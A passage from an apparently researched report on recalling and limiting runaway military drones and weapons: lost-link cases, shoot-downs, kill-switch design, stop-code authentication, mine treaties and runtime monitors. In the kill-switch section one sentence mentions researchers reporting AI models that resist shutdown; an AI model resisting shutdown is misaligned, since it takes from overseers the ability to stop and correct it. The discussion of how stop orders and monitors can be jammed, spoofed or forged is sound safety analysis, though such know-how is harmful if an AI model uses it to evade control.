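On 2 August 2010 the US Navy lost contact with an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, about 75 minutes into a test flight from Patuxent River in Maryland. A Navy spokesman quoted in AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* said a program should have returned it to the airfield immediately. Instead, the helicopter, which weighed up to 3,150 pounds, flew 23 miles north-northwest into the restricted airspace around Washington.

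The Navy blamed a software anomaly, and The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010) adds that an operator's action had contributed. The crew regained control by switching to another ground station, according to FlightGlobal, and the Navy then restricted Fire Scout flights. IEEE Spectrum reports that the crew was without control for about 30 minutes. Nobody was hurt, but the case shows that a link failure can expose a second fault in the procedure for handling it. Engineers may not find this fault until the link fails, because the procedure doesn't run on a normal flight.

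Other aircraft failed to come back. A Predator drone carrying a Hellfire missile lost contact with its ground station in April 2009 and crashed, according to the US Air Force's *Air Force officials release MQ-1 accident report* (2009). Another Predator lost its return link the following month, and nobody had found the crash site when the US Air Force published *Air Force officials release Predator accident report* (2009). A third vanished in September 2017 after its satellite link failed. Investigators could not establish why the link broke, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Lost Satellite Link Leads to Predator Disappearance in CENTCOM*.

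These three losses are weaker evidence against lost-link procedures than the Fire Scout case. An electrical failure could have both disabled the radio and brought down the aircraft, in which case no programmed action would have helped. The losses also don't show how often the procedures fail, because a drone that loses its link and flies home rarely makes the news.

### Shooting down a runaway

If a weapon neither obeys its operator nor stops by itself, its owners can try to shoot it down. This is recall only in a loose sense, but unlike an order, it can succeed even if the weapon's receiver and software have failed. Someone still has to find the weapon, reach it in time, have a safe place to fire, and hit it.

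On 16 August 1956, a Hellcat fighter that the US Navy had converted into a target drone took off from Point Mugu in California and did not respond to radio commands. According to the X-Hunters' *The Battle of Palmdale*, it had thousands of square miles of ocean ahead of it but turned towards Los Angeles. Two Scorpion interceptors fired more than 200 rockets at it and missed every time, according to the Los Angeles Times' *‘Battle of Palmdale’*. The rockets damaged property, and more than 1,000 acres burned. The drone ran out of fuel and crashed in thinly populated desert, so the attempt to stop it did more harm than the crash.

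On 13 September 2009, the US Air Force lost control of an armed MQ-9 Reaper on a combat mission over Afghanistan. Repeated attempts to regain control failed, and the drone was heading for Tajikistan. As a last resort, an F-15E from Bagram Airfield shot it down with a missile before it crossed the border, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine. The drone hit a mountainside, and the US Air Force's *Reaper crashes in Afghanistan* mentions no reports of civilian injuries. Harwood reported in *USAF Shoots Down Out-of-Control Reaper Over Northern Afghanistan* that the Air Force did not know at the time why it had lost control. This was a favourable case because the drone was large, a fighter was within reach, and the ground below was remote.

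An uncontrolled drone is much harder to deal with over a city. On 4 May 2023 a Ukrainian Bayraktar TB2, a Turkish-made armed drone, lost control during a scheduled flight near Kyiv. Ukraine's air force presumed a technical malfunction, according to Espreso's *Ukraine’s air defense downs Bayraktar over Kyiv*. The air force decided that leaving the drone in the sky was more dangerous than shooting at it. Air defences fired for 15 to 20 minutes before a missile brought it down over the centre of the capital, The Aviationist (2023) reported.

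A military may shoot down its own drone for reasons that have little to do with protecting people. On 5 October 2024 a Russian fighter destroyed an S-70 Okhotnik, a Russian stealth drone weighing more than 20 tonnes, near Kostiantynivka in eastern Ukraine. Analysts think Russia lost control of the drone, possibly because of Ukrainian jamming, and shot it down to keep it out of Ukrainian hands. The BBC's *Mystery of Russia's secret weapon downed in Ukraine* notes that neither government had officially explained what happened. The fighter was reportedly a Su-57, though Jennings, in *Ukraine conflict*, cautions that the video does not confirm this. The wreckage still fell in Ukraine. EurAsian Times' *Russia’s 1st “Stealth” Aircraft Shot Down* reports the remains of a glide bomb at the site, so the drone was probably armed.

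An operator who keeps the link has much better options. White (2026), in *US destroyed a lost Reaper drone after hard landing in Middle East*, describes a Reaper that lost power but kept its link, so its crew could still fly it remotely for nearly ten minutes and make a forced landing. US forces then destroyed the drone.

### Strayed drones over the Baltic states

In 2026 Ukrainian attack drones bound for Russian ports repeatedly strayed into the Baltic states, leaving NATO countries to deal with weapons they had not launched. Three drones came down in Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania within about 48 hours in March. One hit the chimney of Estonia's Auvere power station but injured nobody, according to Military Times' *Ukrainian drones hit all three Baltic States* (2026). In Latvia, radar detected a drone only about ten minutes before it exploded. In May, a strike on empty Latvian fuel tanks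 set off a political crisis that brought down the government, according to KURV's *Europe Faces Stray Ukrainian Drones As Kyiv Targets Russian Oil Exports*.

Officials mostly blame Russian jamming and spoofing of satellite navigation for the drones straying. *How Russia is turning Ukraine's drones against NATO* (Livingstone, 2026) reports that Ukraine accuses Russia of redirecting them deliberately, and that Lithuania made a similar accusation in May. In March, Military Times considered it equally possible that the drones had strayed because of defences around Russian ports. In either case, a lost-link timer would have been a poor safeguard, because it measures silence from the operator and would not react to a false position. A drone without an accurate position also cannot reliably fly home.

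A Romanian F-16 shot down one of these drones over Estonia on 19 May. Defense News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone over Estonia* (2026) calls this a first for the region. The drone entered Estonian airspace at about noon, and the fighter destroyed it with a single missile at 12:14, according to Global News' *NATO jet shoots down Ukrainian drone in Estonian airspace* (2026). The drone still flew over Estonia for about 14 minutes, although the Estonian military had been tracking it before it crossed the border and the fighter was already in the air on a training flight.

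NATO fighters failed to stop a drone over Lithuania on the night of 10–11 November. Radar picked it up at about 1.20 a.m., and Euronews' *NATO jets twice tried and failed to shoot down a drone* (2026) also reported dozens of suspected balloon sightings that night. The pilots identified the drone near Kaunas but held their fire because it was over an urban area, according to Daily Baltic's *NATO jets fail twice to shoot down drone over Lithuania* (2026). They later made two attempts to shoot it down. On one, the missile missed and came down in the Biržai district, where police and troops went to the village of Eiminiškės, according to Daily Baltic's *Missile fired at drone falls in Biržai district* (2026). On the other, the fighter had technical problems and landed with its missile, according to the Lithuanian commander quoted in Jauns.lv's *NATO iznīcinātājam, kas ar otro raķeti mēģinājis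 notriekt dronu virs Lietuvas*.

The drone flew on into Latvia. Lithuania's defence minister thought it was probably Ukrainian, but Press.lv's *Промах НАТО над Литвой* notes that nobody had confirmed its origin. Forces can also shoot at the wrong aircraft, including one that has not run away. In February 2026 the US military mistakenly used an anti-drone laser to bring down a US border agency's drone in Texas, according to lawmakers cited in KERA News' *Pentagon mistakenly brings down Border Patrol drone in West Texas, lawmakers say* (2026).

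Of the six runaway or stray aircraft described here that someone tried to shoot down, four were shot down and two escaped. The sample is too small to give a success rate, and it is probably skewed because the press tends to report dramatic cases. Still, these cases show that shooting can fail even against a single aircraft that takes no evasive action, and that missiles that miss can hit something else.

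Most of these aircraft could not choose targets. USNI Blog's *Flightdeck Friday* jokes that the 1956 Hellcat was "operating autonomously, just not by design", but it was not searching for targets. The main dangers were a crash, a border crossing or a capture, so a 15-minute delay often did no harm. A drone that attacked a wrong target every two minutes could make about seven attacks in the 14 minutes the Estonian interception took.

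Location would matter too, since most of the successful shoot-downs happened where the forces that fired could operate freely. An autonomous weapon is more likely to go wrong over enemy territory, where its owner's fighters may be unable to follow. The enemy's air defences may be the only ones in range, and they will try to shoot it down whether or not it is faulty.

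## Kill switches: how a remote stop works and why it can fail

A kill switch is any way for a person to disable a weapon remotely after launch. It requires only a signal, whereas shooting down a runaway weapon requires a second weapon, a clear line of fire and some luck. The simplest kind of kill switch is a software command to hold fire. Another kind, command destruct, destroys the vehicle on receipt of a coded signal. It has a much longer public record because test ranges use it to stop experimental missiles and space rockets that stray off course.

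The main American standard for flight termination systems is RCC 319, the Range Commanders Council's *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025). For an aircraft, moving the control surfaces so that it can no longer fly may be better than setting off an explosion. Either way, the standard requires the termination to be irrevocable, so this kind of kill switch can end a weapon's mission but cannot bring the weapon back.

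### From the console to the charge

A typical command-destruct system works in five steps:

1. A safety officer gives the order at a console, and a ground transmitter broadcasts it. American ranges commonly use 421, 425 or 428 MHz.
2. An antenna on the vehicle picks up the signal and passes it to a radio receiver that handles nothing else.
3. A decoder checks that the signal is a valid order. Older receivers respond to a set combination of tones, while newer ones expect an encrypted digital message.
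4. The receiver sends an electrical signal directly to an arming device, a barrier that keeps the charge from going off by accident before launch. The signal goes no further unless the device is in its armed position.
5. An initiator sets off whatever ends the flight, such as an explosive charge that cuts open the fuel tanks.

Most ranges accept a delay of up to 250 milliseconds between the command and the action that ends the flight. A drone flying at 100 km/h would cover about 7 metres in that time. Brian Hall of NASA told *Aerospace America* that an operator might take three to five seconds to decide whether to send the command. In August 1998 an American Titan IV rocket went out of control about 40 seconds after launch, and a manual command set off its destruct system at 45 seconds.

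Range officers have an easier job than a drone operator in a war, because they watch one vehicle at a time and know where it should be, but they may still choose not to destroy it. In February 1996 a Chinese Long March 3B rocket veered off course just after launch and crashed near a village. China reported six deaths, but independent reports suggest hundreds. The rocket had a destruct system, but a retired US Air Force officer told O'Callaghan that China decided not to use it for fear of hitting valuable buildings near the launch site.

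### Why the stop needs its own parts

The cheapest kill switch uses equipment that the weapon already has. The operator sends a stop order over the normal link, and the weapon's main computer turns off its attack software. As Scharre noted in Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash*, this works only if the link is up and the software still responds to commands. The Patriot crews whose batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003 were close enough to disable the system in person, so they didn't need a working link or responsive software.

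RCC 319 therefore requires the termination system to be as separate as possible from everything else on board. It must keep working even if any other system on the vehicle fails. It has its own power supply, and its receiver connects directly to the arming devices. A drone that flies itself must have a radio channel just for termination. If that channel fails, the drone must stay within an area the range has marked out for evacuation.

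The standard also calls for two copies of most parts, with separate power sources, cables and connectors. Engineers mount the copies far apart, on opposite sides of the vehicle if they can, so that damage to one is less likely to reach the other. Separation matters because the failure of a shared part can disable both copies. Suppose, using invented figures, that each copy fails 3 times in 100. If the failures are independent, both copies fail together about once in 1,100 attempts (0.03 squared). But if both rely on one battery that fails once in 200 attempts, the whole system fails about once in 170 attempts, and a third copy would hardly help.

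It is hard to make the two receivers fully independent. The standard lets them share one antenna, and a jammer that blocks one receiver will also block another on the same frequency. If either receiver can trigger the charge alone, adding a second also adds a way to stop the vehicle by mistake. The standard therefore requires that no single failure block a genuine termination or cause an accidental one that puts people at unacceptable risk.

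These rules also cover software. Engineers have to consider what happens if one bit in memory flips or if the processor jumps to the wrong instruction. The code must not contain hidden functions, and the range will not approve the system until independent reviewers have checked it. Researchers have reported AI models that resist shutdown, but those experiments did not involve weapon software.

### How many tests a claim of 0.999 needs

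RCC 319 requires a predicted reliability of at least 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence. This means the system should fail no more than once in 1,000 attempts, and a less reliable system should have had at most a 5 per cent chance of producing the same evidence.

Suppose engineers tried to show this by testing alone. A system with a reliability of exactly 0.999 passes n independent tests in a row with probability 0.999^n. The engineers need enough tests to bring that probability down to 5 per cent:

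0.999^n ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

They would need 2,995 tests without a single fault. If one test failed, they would need about 4,740 in total.

| Reliability claimed at 95% confidence | Fault-free tests needed |
|---|---|
| 0.9 | 29 |
| 0.95 | 59 |
| 0.99 | 299 |
| 0.999 | 2,995 |

The standard accepts that a rocket's destruct system meets the requirement if its maker follows the rules on design, component testing and checks before flight, without launching 2,995 rockets to test it. The 0.999 figure is therefore an engineering prediction, not a measured success rate.

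It also leaves out the ground equipment that sends the order. US launch rules, in a copy that CustomsMobile last checked in February 2026, set the same figure for that equipment. If both systems only just meet it and fail independently, the order works about 998 times in 1,000. These figures cover equipment faults but not an enemy trying to block the signal.

A drone maker could run far more tests than a rocket company, at least for a stop that only cuts power to the firing circuit. Putting 100 drones through 30 trials each would give 3,000 tests. But the formula applies only if the tests are independent and resemble real use. All 100 drones would run the same software, and trials in a quiet field would reveal little about how the receiver performs near a jammer.

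### Starship's 40 seconds

On 20 April 2023, SpaceX launched its Starship rocket from Texas on its first full test flight. According to SpaceX's account, reported by SpaceNews, leaking propellant started fires that cut connections to the primary flight computer, and the company lost control of the rocket. The rocket began to tumble. An onboard safety system then issued a destruct command, according to the US aviation regulator, the FAA (2023). The detonators fired as expected, but the rocket stayed in one piece for about 40 seconds before it broke up over the Gulf of Mexico.

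The flight tested the last step of the stop chain, in which the order takes physical effect, but not a radio link, because the command came from the rocket itself. Although fire had damaged connections to the flight computer, the system detected the problem, issued the command and fired the detonators. The explosion then did not destroy the rocket as intended.

SpaceX's chief executive, Elon Musk, said the charges took far too long to rupture the tanks. According to Foust's *Starship after the dust settles*, Musk's remedy was more detonation cord (a tube filled with explosive), particularly for high altitudes. Musk also thought thicker air had helped break up the rocket as it fell. The FAA did not release the investigation report because it contained proprietary and export-controlled information, so the public explanation of the delay rests mainly on Musk's account.

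The investigation led to 63 corrective actions, including more analysis and testing of the safety system. SpaceX fitted larger explosive charges, according to OPB's *A ‘successful failure’* (2023), and the system triggered on the second flight that November. In January 2025 the system broke up another Starship three minutes after SpaceX lost contact, CBS News reports. The larger charges appear to have fixed the problem.

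A test that checked only whether the detonators fired would have missed this fault. A drone could have a similar fault if its software acknowledged a stop order but its warhead stayed armed. A drone flying at 100 km/h would travel another 1.1 km if it took 40 seconds to stop.

### Forged orders and refused orders

A kill switch can also stop a vehicle that is working properly. In May 2017 a safety officer in New Zealand ended the first test flight of the Electron rocket after losing contact with it. Rocket Lab, the rocket's maker, later traced the lost contact to a programming error in ground equipment, as O'Callaghan recounts.

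In a war, the enemy would try to trigger the remote stop. If a weapon accepts any simple stop signal, its owner can stop it easily, but so can anyone else with a transmitter. Authentication, the check that an order is genuine, blocks forged orders, but each added check can also cause the weapon to reject a genuine one.

Frankel (1990), a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, calculated how hard it would be to guess a stop code in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction*. Frankel considered a code of 32 binary digits, which has about 4.3 billion combinations. An enemy with 100 tries would have about one chance in 43 million of finding it. A fast computer could try every combination, so Frankel's receiver would accept signals only for a very short time.

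Limiting the number of tries creates a different weakness. If a receiver locks after 100 wrong codes, an enemy can send 100 wrong codes and lock out the weapon's owner. If the receiver listens only at set times, the operator has to wait for the next one, and the enemy needs to jam the signal only at those times.

A 128-digit code has too many combinations for an enemy to guess, so the receiver doesn't need to limit the number of tries. However, a longer code is more likely to be corrupted on the way. Suppose interference corrupts one digit in 100 and the receiver rejects any code with an error. A 32-digit code then gets through 72 per cent of the time, and a 128-digit code only 28 per cent. If the operator sends the code six times, as Frankel assumed, the chance that at least one copy arrives intact is over 99.9 per cent for the short code and 86 per cent for the long one. Designers can add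 extra digits that let the receiver correct errors, but the order then takes longer to send.

An enemy might also record a genuine stop order and replay it to other weapons. Single-use codes prevent this, but the weapon and its operator must then use the same next code. If their codes don't match, the weapon will reject a genuine order.

Finally, someone might steal the code. Frankel suggested splitting it between several control centres so that no single theft would be enough. The table shows the effect if the operator can reach each centre 90 per cent of the time, an enemy has a 5 per cent chance of stealing each centre's part of the code, and all these events are independent. Both figures are invented.

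| Who holds the code | Genuine order can go out | Enemy can forge an order |
|---|---|---|
| One centre holds all of it | 90% | 5% |
| Three centres each hold all of it | 99.9% | 14% |
| Two centres hold half each | 81% | 0.25% |
| Three centres hold pieces, and any two are enough | 97% | 0.7% |

Giving everyone the whole code makes a genuine order more likely to go out but nearly triples the risk of forgery. Requiring both halves lowers the risk of forgery but makes a genuine order less likely to go out. The last arrangement does better than a single centre on both measures, so better design can reduce the trade-off, although it needs more centres and more communication between them.

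### The dispute over destroying nuclear missiles in flight

Frankel wanted the United States and the Soviet Union to be able to destroy their own nuclear missiles after an accidental or unauthorised launch. Both countries had promised in 1971 to make every effort to render harmless or destroy a weapon involved in such an accident. In 1990, however, the United States could remotely destroy a test missile in flight but not a nuclear-armed one.

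Under Frankel's proposal, satellites and radar would detect every launch. If a launch was unauthorised, people with the authority to order a nuclear strike would send a coded destruct signal through satellites. He calculated that a transmitter of about 12 watts in high orbit would be enough to send it. The missile would usually have to explode in space, because its engines might have finished burning by the time anyone decided to destroy it. Disarming the warhead would be cheaper, but the country in its path would need to see proof that the warhead had been destroyed before deciding whether to retaliate.

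The military's objection was that an enemy might steal the codes. Amida's *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight* cites General Power, a former head of the US Strategic Air Command, who warned that any recall or self-destruct mechanism would let people with inside knowledge "dud" the weapon. The article also quotes the writer Eric Schlosser, who found that the command had refused to put destruct systems on operational missiles because it feared the Soviets might find a way to detonate them all in midflight. Retired submarine commanders also told Frankel that they disliked the added complexity and possible unreliability.

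Frankel replied that designers could make theft very difficult. Besides splitting the codes, they could change them regularly and scramble each new one with a secret random key. Suppose the code is 011010 and the key is 110110. The missile base writes 1 wherever the two digits match and 0 wherever they differ, which gives 010011, and sends that to the control centre. The centre repeats the operation with its own copy of the key to recover 011010. An eavesdropper without the key learns nothing about the code, as long as nobody uses the key again.

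Frankel accepted that no system could eliminate the risk of espionage. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, had told him that "the President would want to be told that there is no risk." Frankel therefore added a disable code. After an irrevocable decision to go to war, commanders could send this code to switch off the destruct receivers, making stolen destruct codes useless.

A code that disables the destruct system is a good answer to the fear of stolen destruct codes, but it is another secret to protect. Anyone who launched a missile without permission and also had the disable code could make the missile unstoppable. For this reason, Frankel would have kept disable codes high in the chain of command. Using the code would also leave leaders unable to recall the missile if they changed their minds.

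A reliable stop might also make leaders more willing to launch. Frankel argued that the ability to abort would give them about 20 more minutes to check whether a reported attack was real. He admitted that a president might use that ability to "play chicken" with missiles in flight, though he thought this scenario unrealistic. The risk seems greater with drones, because a commander who believes a drone is easy to recall might launch it on weaker evidence.

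### How much of this applies to cheap drones

The military's objection is weaker for a single cheap drone. An army can tolerate losing a few drones to forged stop orders, so it could accept looser authentication if that helped real orders get through more often. But if one code stops every drone, General Power's warning applies again, because someone who stole it could bring down the whole fleet.

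Drones are also much easier to capture than nuclear missiles. If every drone contains the same secret code, the enemy needs to recover and read only one. Ukrainian specialists did this kind of reading with the unencrypted module after the Zaporizhzhia strike. Giving each drone its own code limits the damage from a capture but slows a mass recall. At the heartbeat's rate of 10 bits a second, sending a separate 100-bit order to each of 1,000 drones would take nearly three hours.

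Digital signatures would solve much of this problem. The operator would sign the order with a secret key, and each drone would carry only a public key, which can check a signature but not create one. Capturing a drone would not help the enemy forge an order, and one broadcast could stop the whole fleet. A common type of signature is 512 bits long, so it would take about 51 seconds to send at the same slow rate, not counting error correction or repeats. The army would still have to protect the secret key, and each drone would still have to reject old orders that an enemy replayed.

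Frankel's proposal depends on conditions that most drones lack. A missile in space has a clear path to a satellite and stays in flight for many minutes. He also expected the system to be most useful short of all-out war, while communications still worked. Attack drones fly low, often for only a few minutes, with jammers nearby. Satellites can detect a missile launch, but nothing comparable reveals that a drone has selected the wrong target.

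His disable code would suit autonomous weapons poorly. If an army switched off its stop receivers once it had decided to fight, it could not recall its weapons when it most needed to.

A drone is easier to stop in one respect, though, because its owner doesn't have to prove to another nuclear power that the weapon is gone. Cutting the firing circuit or the motor may be enough. RCC 319 allows small vehicles to omit physically separate copies of each part if the range approves, so a simpler system is possible where space is limited.

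A separate receiver would also limit what an enemy could do with a forged order. Scharre warned in Defense One that a hacker would need to change only an autonomous weapon's high-level instructions, and its software would carry them out. If the receiver can only stop the weapon, a forged order sent to it can end a mission but cannot assign a new target. The receiver would add cost and weight, and it would need an antenna, which the makers of the autonomous Molniya left out.

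## Limits built into the weapon that need no link

A drone without an antenna cannot receive an order to stop, but its designers can still make it stop by itself. A clock can end its mission after half an hour, for example, or a boundary can keep it out of a town. These limits apply throughout the mission, whereas a lost-link timer starts only when the operator's signal disappears. They work even if nobody has noticed a fault, and an enemy cannot defeat them by jamming the link.

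| Limit | What it measures | What triggers it | How it breaks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clock | Time since launch | The set time runs out | A restart puts the clock back to zero |
| Boundary | The weapon's position | The weapon reaches a line on its map | False satellite signals shift the measured position |
| Cap on attacks | Shots fired | The count reaches the maximum | The counter resets, or decoys use up the count |
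| Target list | How well an object matches stored signatures | No match, so the weapon holds its fire | A civilian object resembles a listed target |
| Fuel | Nothing | The tank or battery runs out | The weapon may search for hours first, then come down armed |
| Self-destruct or self-neutralisation | Usually time | A timer runs out | The timer or charge fails and leaves a live weapon |
| Self-deactivation | Nothing | A part such as a battery runs down | It can take months, and the explosive remains |

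### Clocks, boundaries and counters

A clock is hard for an enemy to interfere with because it needs no signal from outside the weapon. Even a cheap quartz clock gains or loses only a few seconds a day. But if a brief power failure resets the clock 29 minutes into a 30-minute mission, the weapon could run for almost an hour in total. A clock also doesn't end the mission early when a fault begins. If a fault is equally likely to start at any moment of a 30-minute mission, the weapon will have 15 minutes left on average when it does.

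A weapon can keep to a boundary only as accurately as it knows its own position, which it usually gets from navigation satellites. Suppose a drone flying east has to stop at the edge of a town, and a spoofed signal makes it calculate a position 5 km west of its true one. The drone will fly 5 km past the edge before its calculated position reaches the boundary.

A drone can also track its position with inertial sensors, which measure its own acceleration and so ignore false radio signals. But small errors build up. If the measured acceleration is wrong by a constant amount b, then after t seconds:

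position error = ½ × b × t²

An error of 0.01 metres per second squared in measured acceleration, about a thousandth of gravity, makes the drone's position wrong by 18 metres after one minute and by 1.8 km after ten. Inertial sensors are therefore more useful as a check on satellite navigation than as a replacement for it. The drone can ignore a satellite position that suddenly jumps by 5 km, but an enemy who shifts the false position slowly may escape the check.

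The boundary also has to apply to targets. Otherwise a drone that stays inside its area could fire a missile at something outside it.

A cap on attacks limits the harm most directly. With a cap of C attacks and a clock of L minutes, the earlier formula for a weapon with M shots and r attacks a minute becomes:

wrong attacks ≤ the smallest of M, C and r × L

The eight-missile drone from the earlier example could fire all its missiles within a 30-minute limit. A cap of two attacks would prevent more than two wrong ones, but the drone would also have to return after two correct ones.

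A target list works best where few other objects resemble the target, and few battlefields on land are as empty as deep water. Work's paper for CNAS describes weapons that compare each object with a library of approved signatures and attack only those that match. He considers the risk from the CAPTOR mine extremely low because it listened only for submarines, there were no civilian objects in the deep water around it, and friendly submarines knew where the minefields were.

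Fuel is the one limit that no software fault can remove, but designers choose the amount for range, which can make the weapon less safe. LOCAAS, the small munition that the Pentagon never fielded, could fly up to 70 miles before it began to search. The closer its targets were, the more fuel it had left for searching. With fuel as its only limit, it could have searched the widest area near its launch point, where its own side's troops were more likely to be.

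### What the rules for mines require

Mines have the longest record of built-in limits. A sea mine that explodes when a ship touches it attacks without a person choosing the target, and its owner usually has no way to recall it. In 1907 governments agreed on rules for such mines in Hague Convention VIII, which the U.S. State Department has published in full. The convention forbids:

- unanchored contact mines, unless they become harmless at most one hour after the person who laid them stops controlling them
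- anchored contact mines that do not become harmless as soon as they break loose
- torpedoes that do not become harmless when they have missed their mark

The one-hour limit on drifting mines resembles a lost-link timer because it starts when human control ends. An anchored mine that stays in place has no fixed deadline. Governments at war promised only to do their utmost to make it harmless "within a limited time".

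The convention had large gaps. States whose mines did not comply had to convert them "as soon as possible". The rules applied only if every country fighting in a war had joined, and according to the article *1907 Hague Convention VIII*, they have never strictly applied in any war since. They effectively exclude modern influence mines, which a ship can set off without touching them. The convention has still influenced customary law, the rules that bind states through established practice.

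*Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), usually known as Amended Protocol II, requires every anti-personnel mine scattered by artillery or aircraft to have a self-destruct mechanism and, as a backup, a self-deactivation feature. At most 10 per cent of activated mines may fail to self-destruct within 30 days, and at most 1 in 1,000 may still work as a mine after 120 days.

Suppose an army scatters 10,000 such mines and all of them activate:

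- After 30 days, up to 1,000 may have failed to self-destruct (10% of 10,000).
- After 120 days, up to 10 may still work (0.1% of 10,000).

If 1,000 mines fail to self-destruct, the backup must not fail in more than 10 of them, or 1 in 100. Two fairly ordinary mechanisms together can therefore meet a strict standard, provided that one fault does not disable both. But up to 1,000 mines could stay dangerous for up to three more months while their batteries run down.

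These figures are design standards, so they do not show how mines perform in use. The protocol also let governments postpone compliance by up to nine years for mines they already had. It requires scattered anti-vehicle mines to self-destruct or self-neutralise, and to have a backup, only "to the extent feasible".

### Failure rates in the field

GAO's *Military Operations* (2002), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, compared official failure rates for self-destructing mines with what a contractor found in Kuwait after the 1991 Gulf War. US forces reported using about 118,000 of these mines, set to self-destruct after 4 hours, 48 hours or 15 days. The Department of Defense claimed that 1 in 10,000 would fail to self-destruct, which would have left about 12. The contractor, CMS, reported 1,977 dud mines in one of Kuwait's seven clearance sectors.

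| Source of the figure | Failures per 10,000 mines |
|---|---|
| Department of Defense claim | 1 |
| CMS finds in one sector, as a share of all mines used | About 170 |
| US Army field manual, 1998 | 200 to 500 |
| Most that Amended Protocol II allows after 30 days | 1,000 |

Proving-ground tests did support the official claim. Over 14 years, the military tested almost 67,000 mines, and none remained live. By the same arithmetic as for kill switches, that many tests without a failure support a failure rate below about 1 in 22,000. The sample was large enough, but battlefield conditions can differ from those at a proving ground. According to military manuals and reports cited by GAO, mines become less reliable on sand, snow, slopes and hard surfaces, and in extreme temperatures.

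The department called the contractor's data unreliable but offered no other figures. CMS did report one odd number, finding 746 RAAM anti-tank mines when US forces had reported firing only 432. Some military experts suggested that the forces had used many thousands more mines than they recorded. That could explain only a small part of the gap, because at a failure rate of 1 in 10,000, it would take nearly 20 million mines to leave 1,977 duds, more than the entire US stockpile of about 19 million at the time.

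The Department of Defense raised a better objection in its reply, arguing that GAO had confused unexploded ordnance with landmines and so overstated the failure rate. A mine that never armed is a dud, but its self-destruct mechanism has not necessarily failed. When the military tested the Volcano system, 66 of 564 mines failed, but 24 of those had never armed, and testers recorded only one dud that could still explode. Amended Protocol II likewise counts only activated mines.

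CMS's count is therefore a poor measure of how many live mines remained. Even so, a planner would be wiser to rely on the Army's own manual than on the department's figure. The manual gives a failure rate of 2 to 5 per cent, which is at least 200 times the department's but would satisfy the treaty's 30-day standard.

The backup is harder to judge. The department claimed that batteries would run down within 120 days in more than 99.999 per cent of mines. A mine with a dead battery can't work as designed, but it still contains explosive. CMS staff told GAO that what they thought were US Gator mines had exploded with no apparent trigger more than a year after the war. They suspected that the desert heat had set the mines off.

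### Torpedoes that turned back

On the night of 24 October 1944, the US submarine Tang fired its last torpedo at a damaged Japanese transport in the Formosa Strait. The crew had spent about an hour checking the last two torpedoes and had seen the steering mechanism move freely, but the torpedo veered sharply left as soon as it was fired. Tang went to emergency speed to escape, but the torpedo struck it near the stern about 20 seconds after firing. Only nine men survived, according to *U.S.S. Tang (SS-306)*, the US Navy's report on the loss.

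The crew noticed the fault and reacted almost at once, but had no way to send the torpedo an order. The torpedo had a built-in limit. A small propeller, which turned as the torpedo moved through the water, armed the warhead only after about 200 yards, or 12 seconds. In 20 seconds at its normal speed, the torpedo would have covered about 330 yards, so the warhead was armed when it hit.

If the torpedo's path was roughly a circle of that length, it was never much more than 100 yards from where it started. Because the arming device measured how far the torpedo had travelled rather than how far it was from the crew, it could work perfectly and still fail to protect them.

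The Navy also had evidence that a circling torpedo had sunk another of its submarines, Tullibee, that March. According to Naval History and Heritage Command's *Torpedo Versus Torpedo*, the Navy never completely solved the same problem in the older Mark 14 torpedo. After the war, the Navy was developing a device to prevent circular runs. Such a device typically uses a gyroscope to detect when a torpedo has turned too far from its launch heading, then shuts the torpedo down. The post-war Mark 35 had a feature to stop it turning back on the ship that launched it, according to NavWeaps. The crew could also set upper and lower depth limits for its search.

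Homing torpedoes needed depth limits because they steered towards the noise of ships. The Naval Submarine League's *WWII Development of Homing Torpedoes 1940-1946* describes several. The air-dropped Fido had a ceiling at a depth of about 40 feet, so that it would attack submerged submarines and leave surface ships alone. A version for submarines had a floor instead, to protect the submarine that fired it. These limits relied on water pressure, which an enemy cannot fake by radio. Some later models ran straight ahead for a set distance before they began to search.

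The limits did not always work. A homing torpedo once chased the British carrier HMS Biter. As an added precaution, Allied commanders did not let their aircraft drop homing torpedoes while working with surface ships hunting submarines.

### A simple program that overrides a complex one

Fido's ceiling was an early example of the idea behind a runtime monitor. The torpedo's homing system normally steered it towards a sound, but a simple depth control took over if it rose above 40 feet. In a modern weapon, a runtime monitor is a simple, separately tested program that overrides a complex one when the weapon crosses a limit. It might work like this:

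1. The monitor reads the time, the weapon's position and the number of attacks.
2. It compares each reading with a limit that people set before launch.
3. While every reading is within its limit, the monitor lets the main software steer and fire.
4. If a reading reaches its limit or goes missing, the monitor cuts the firing circuit and hands control to a simple fallback, such as flying to a safe area.

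To enforce a boundary, the monitor has to act before the weapon reaches it. A drone flying at 100 km/h covers 28 metres in a second. If the drone takes one second to react, needs 50 metres to turn and its position estimate may be off by 100 metres, the monitor must intervene about 180 metres before the boundary.

Engineers can trust the limit without fully understanding the software that chooses targets, which is the main benefit. That software may be a neural network with millions of internal values, and nobody can test it on every possible scene. The monitor makes only three comparisons, and each reading can be within its limit, beyond it or missing. Engineers can test all 27 combinations (3 × 3 × 3), but they also have to test how the monitor handles false readings.

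Like a kill switch, a monitor needs its own parts. If it shares a satellite receiver with the main software, one spoofed signal can mislead both. Designers can also use a heartbeat inside the weapon, so that the firing circuit works only while the monitor keeps sending a signal.

The monitor's greatest weakness is that it can check position, time and count, but not whether the weapon has identified a target correctly. To judge that, it would need its own recognition system, which would be about as complex and hard to test as the one it supervises.

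Some simple checks can partly distinguish targets from other objects. The Mk 37 torpedo rejected stationary objects, including false targets, by measuring an echo's Doppler shift, a change in pitch that reveals movement, according to Naval Submarine League's *Post WWII Submarine Launched/ Heavy weight Torpedoes*. A moving merchant ship could still have passed the check. Fido's depth ceiling was useful because a submerged submarine is deeper than a surface ship. An army truck and a civilian truck may have the same size, speed and temperature, so a monitor can't rely on such simple measurements to tell them apart.

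### How far limits can replace recall

The drone that killed three people in Zaporizhzhia could still have killed them if it had carried every limit described here. Its short flight and single strike near the petrol station would almost certainly have stayed within a 15-minute time limit, a 500-metre boundary around the station and a cap of one attack, so a runtime monitor would not have intervened.

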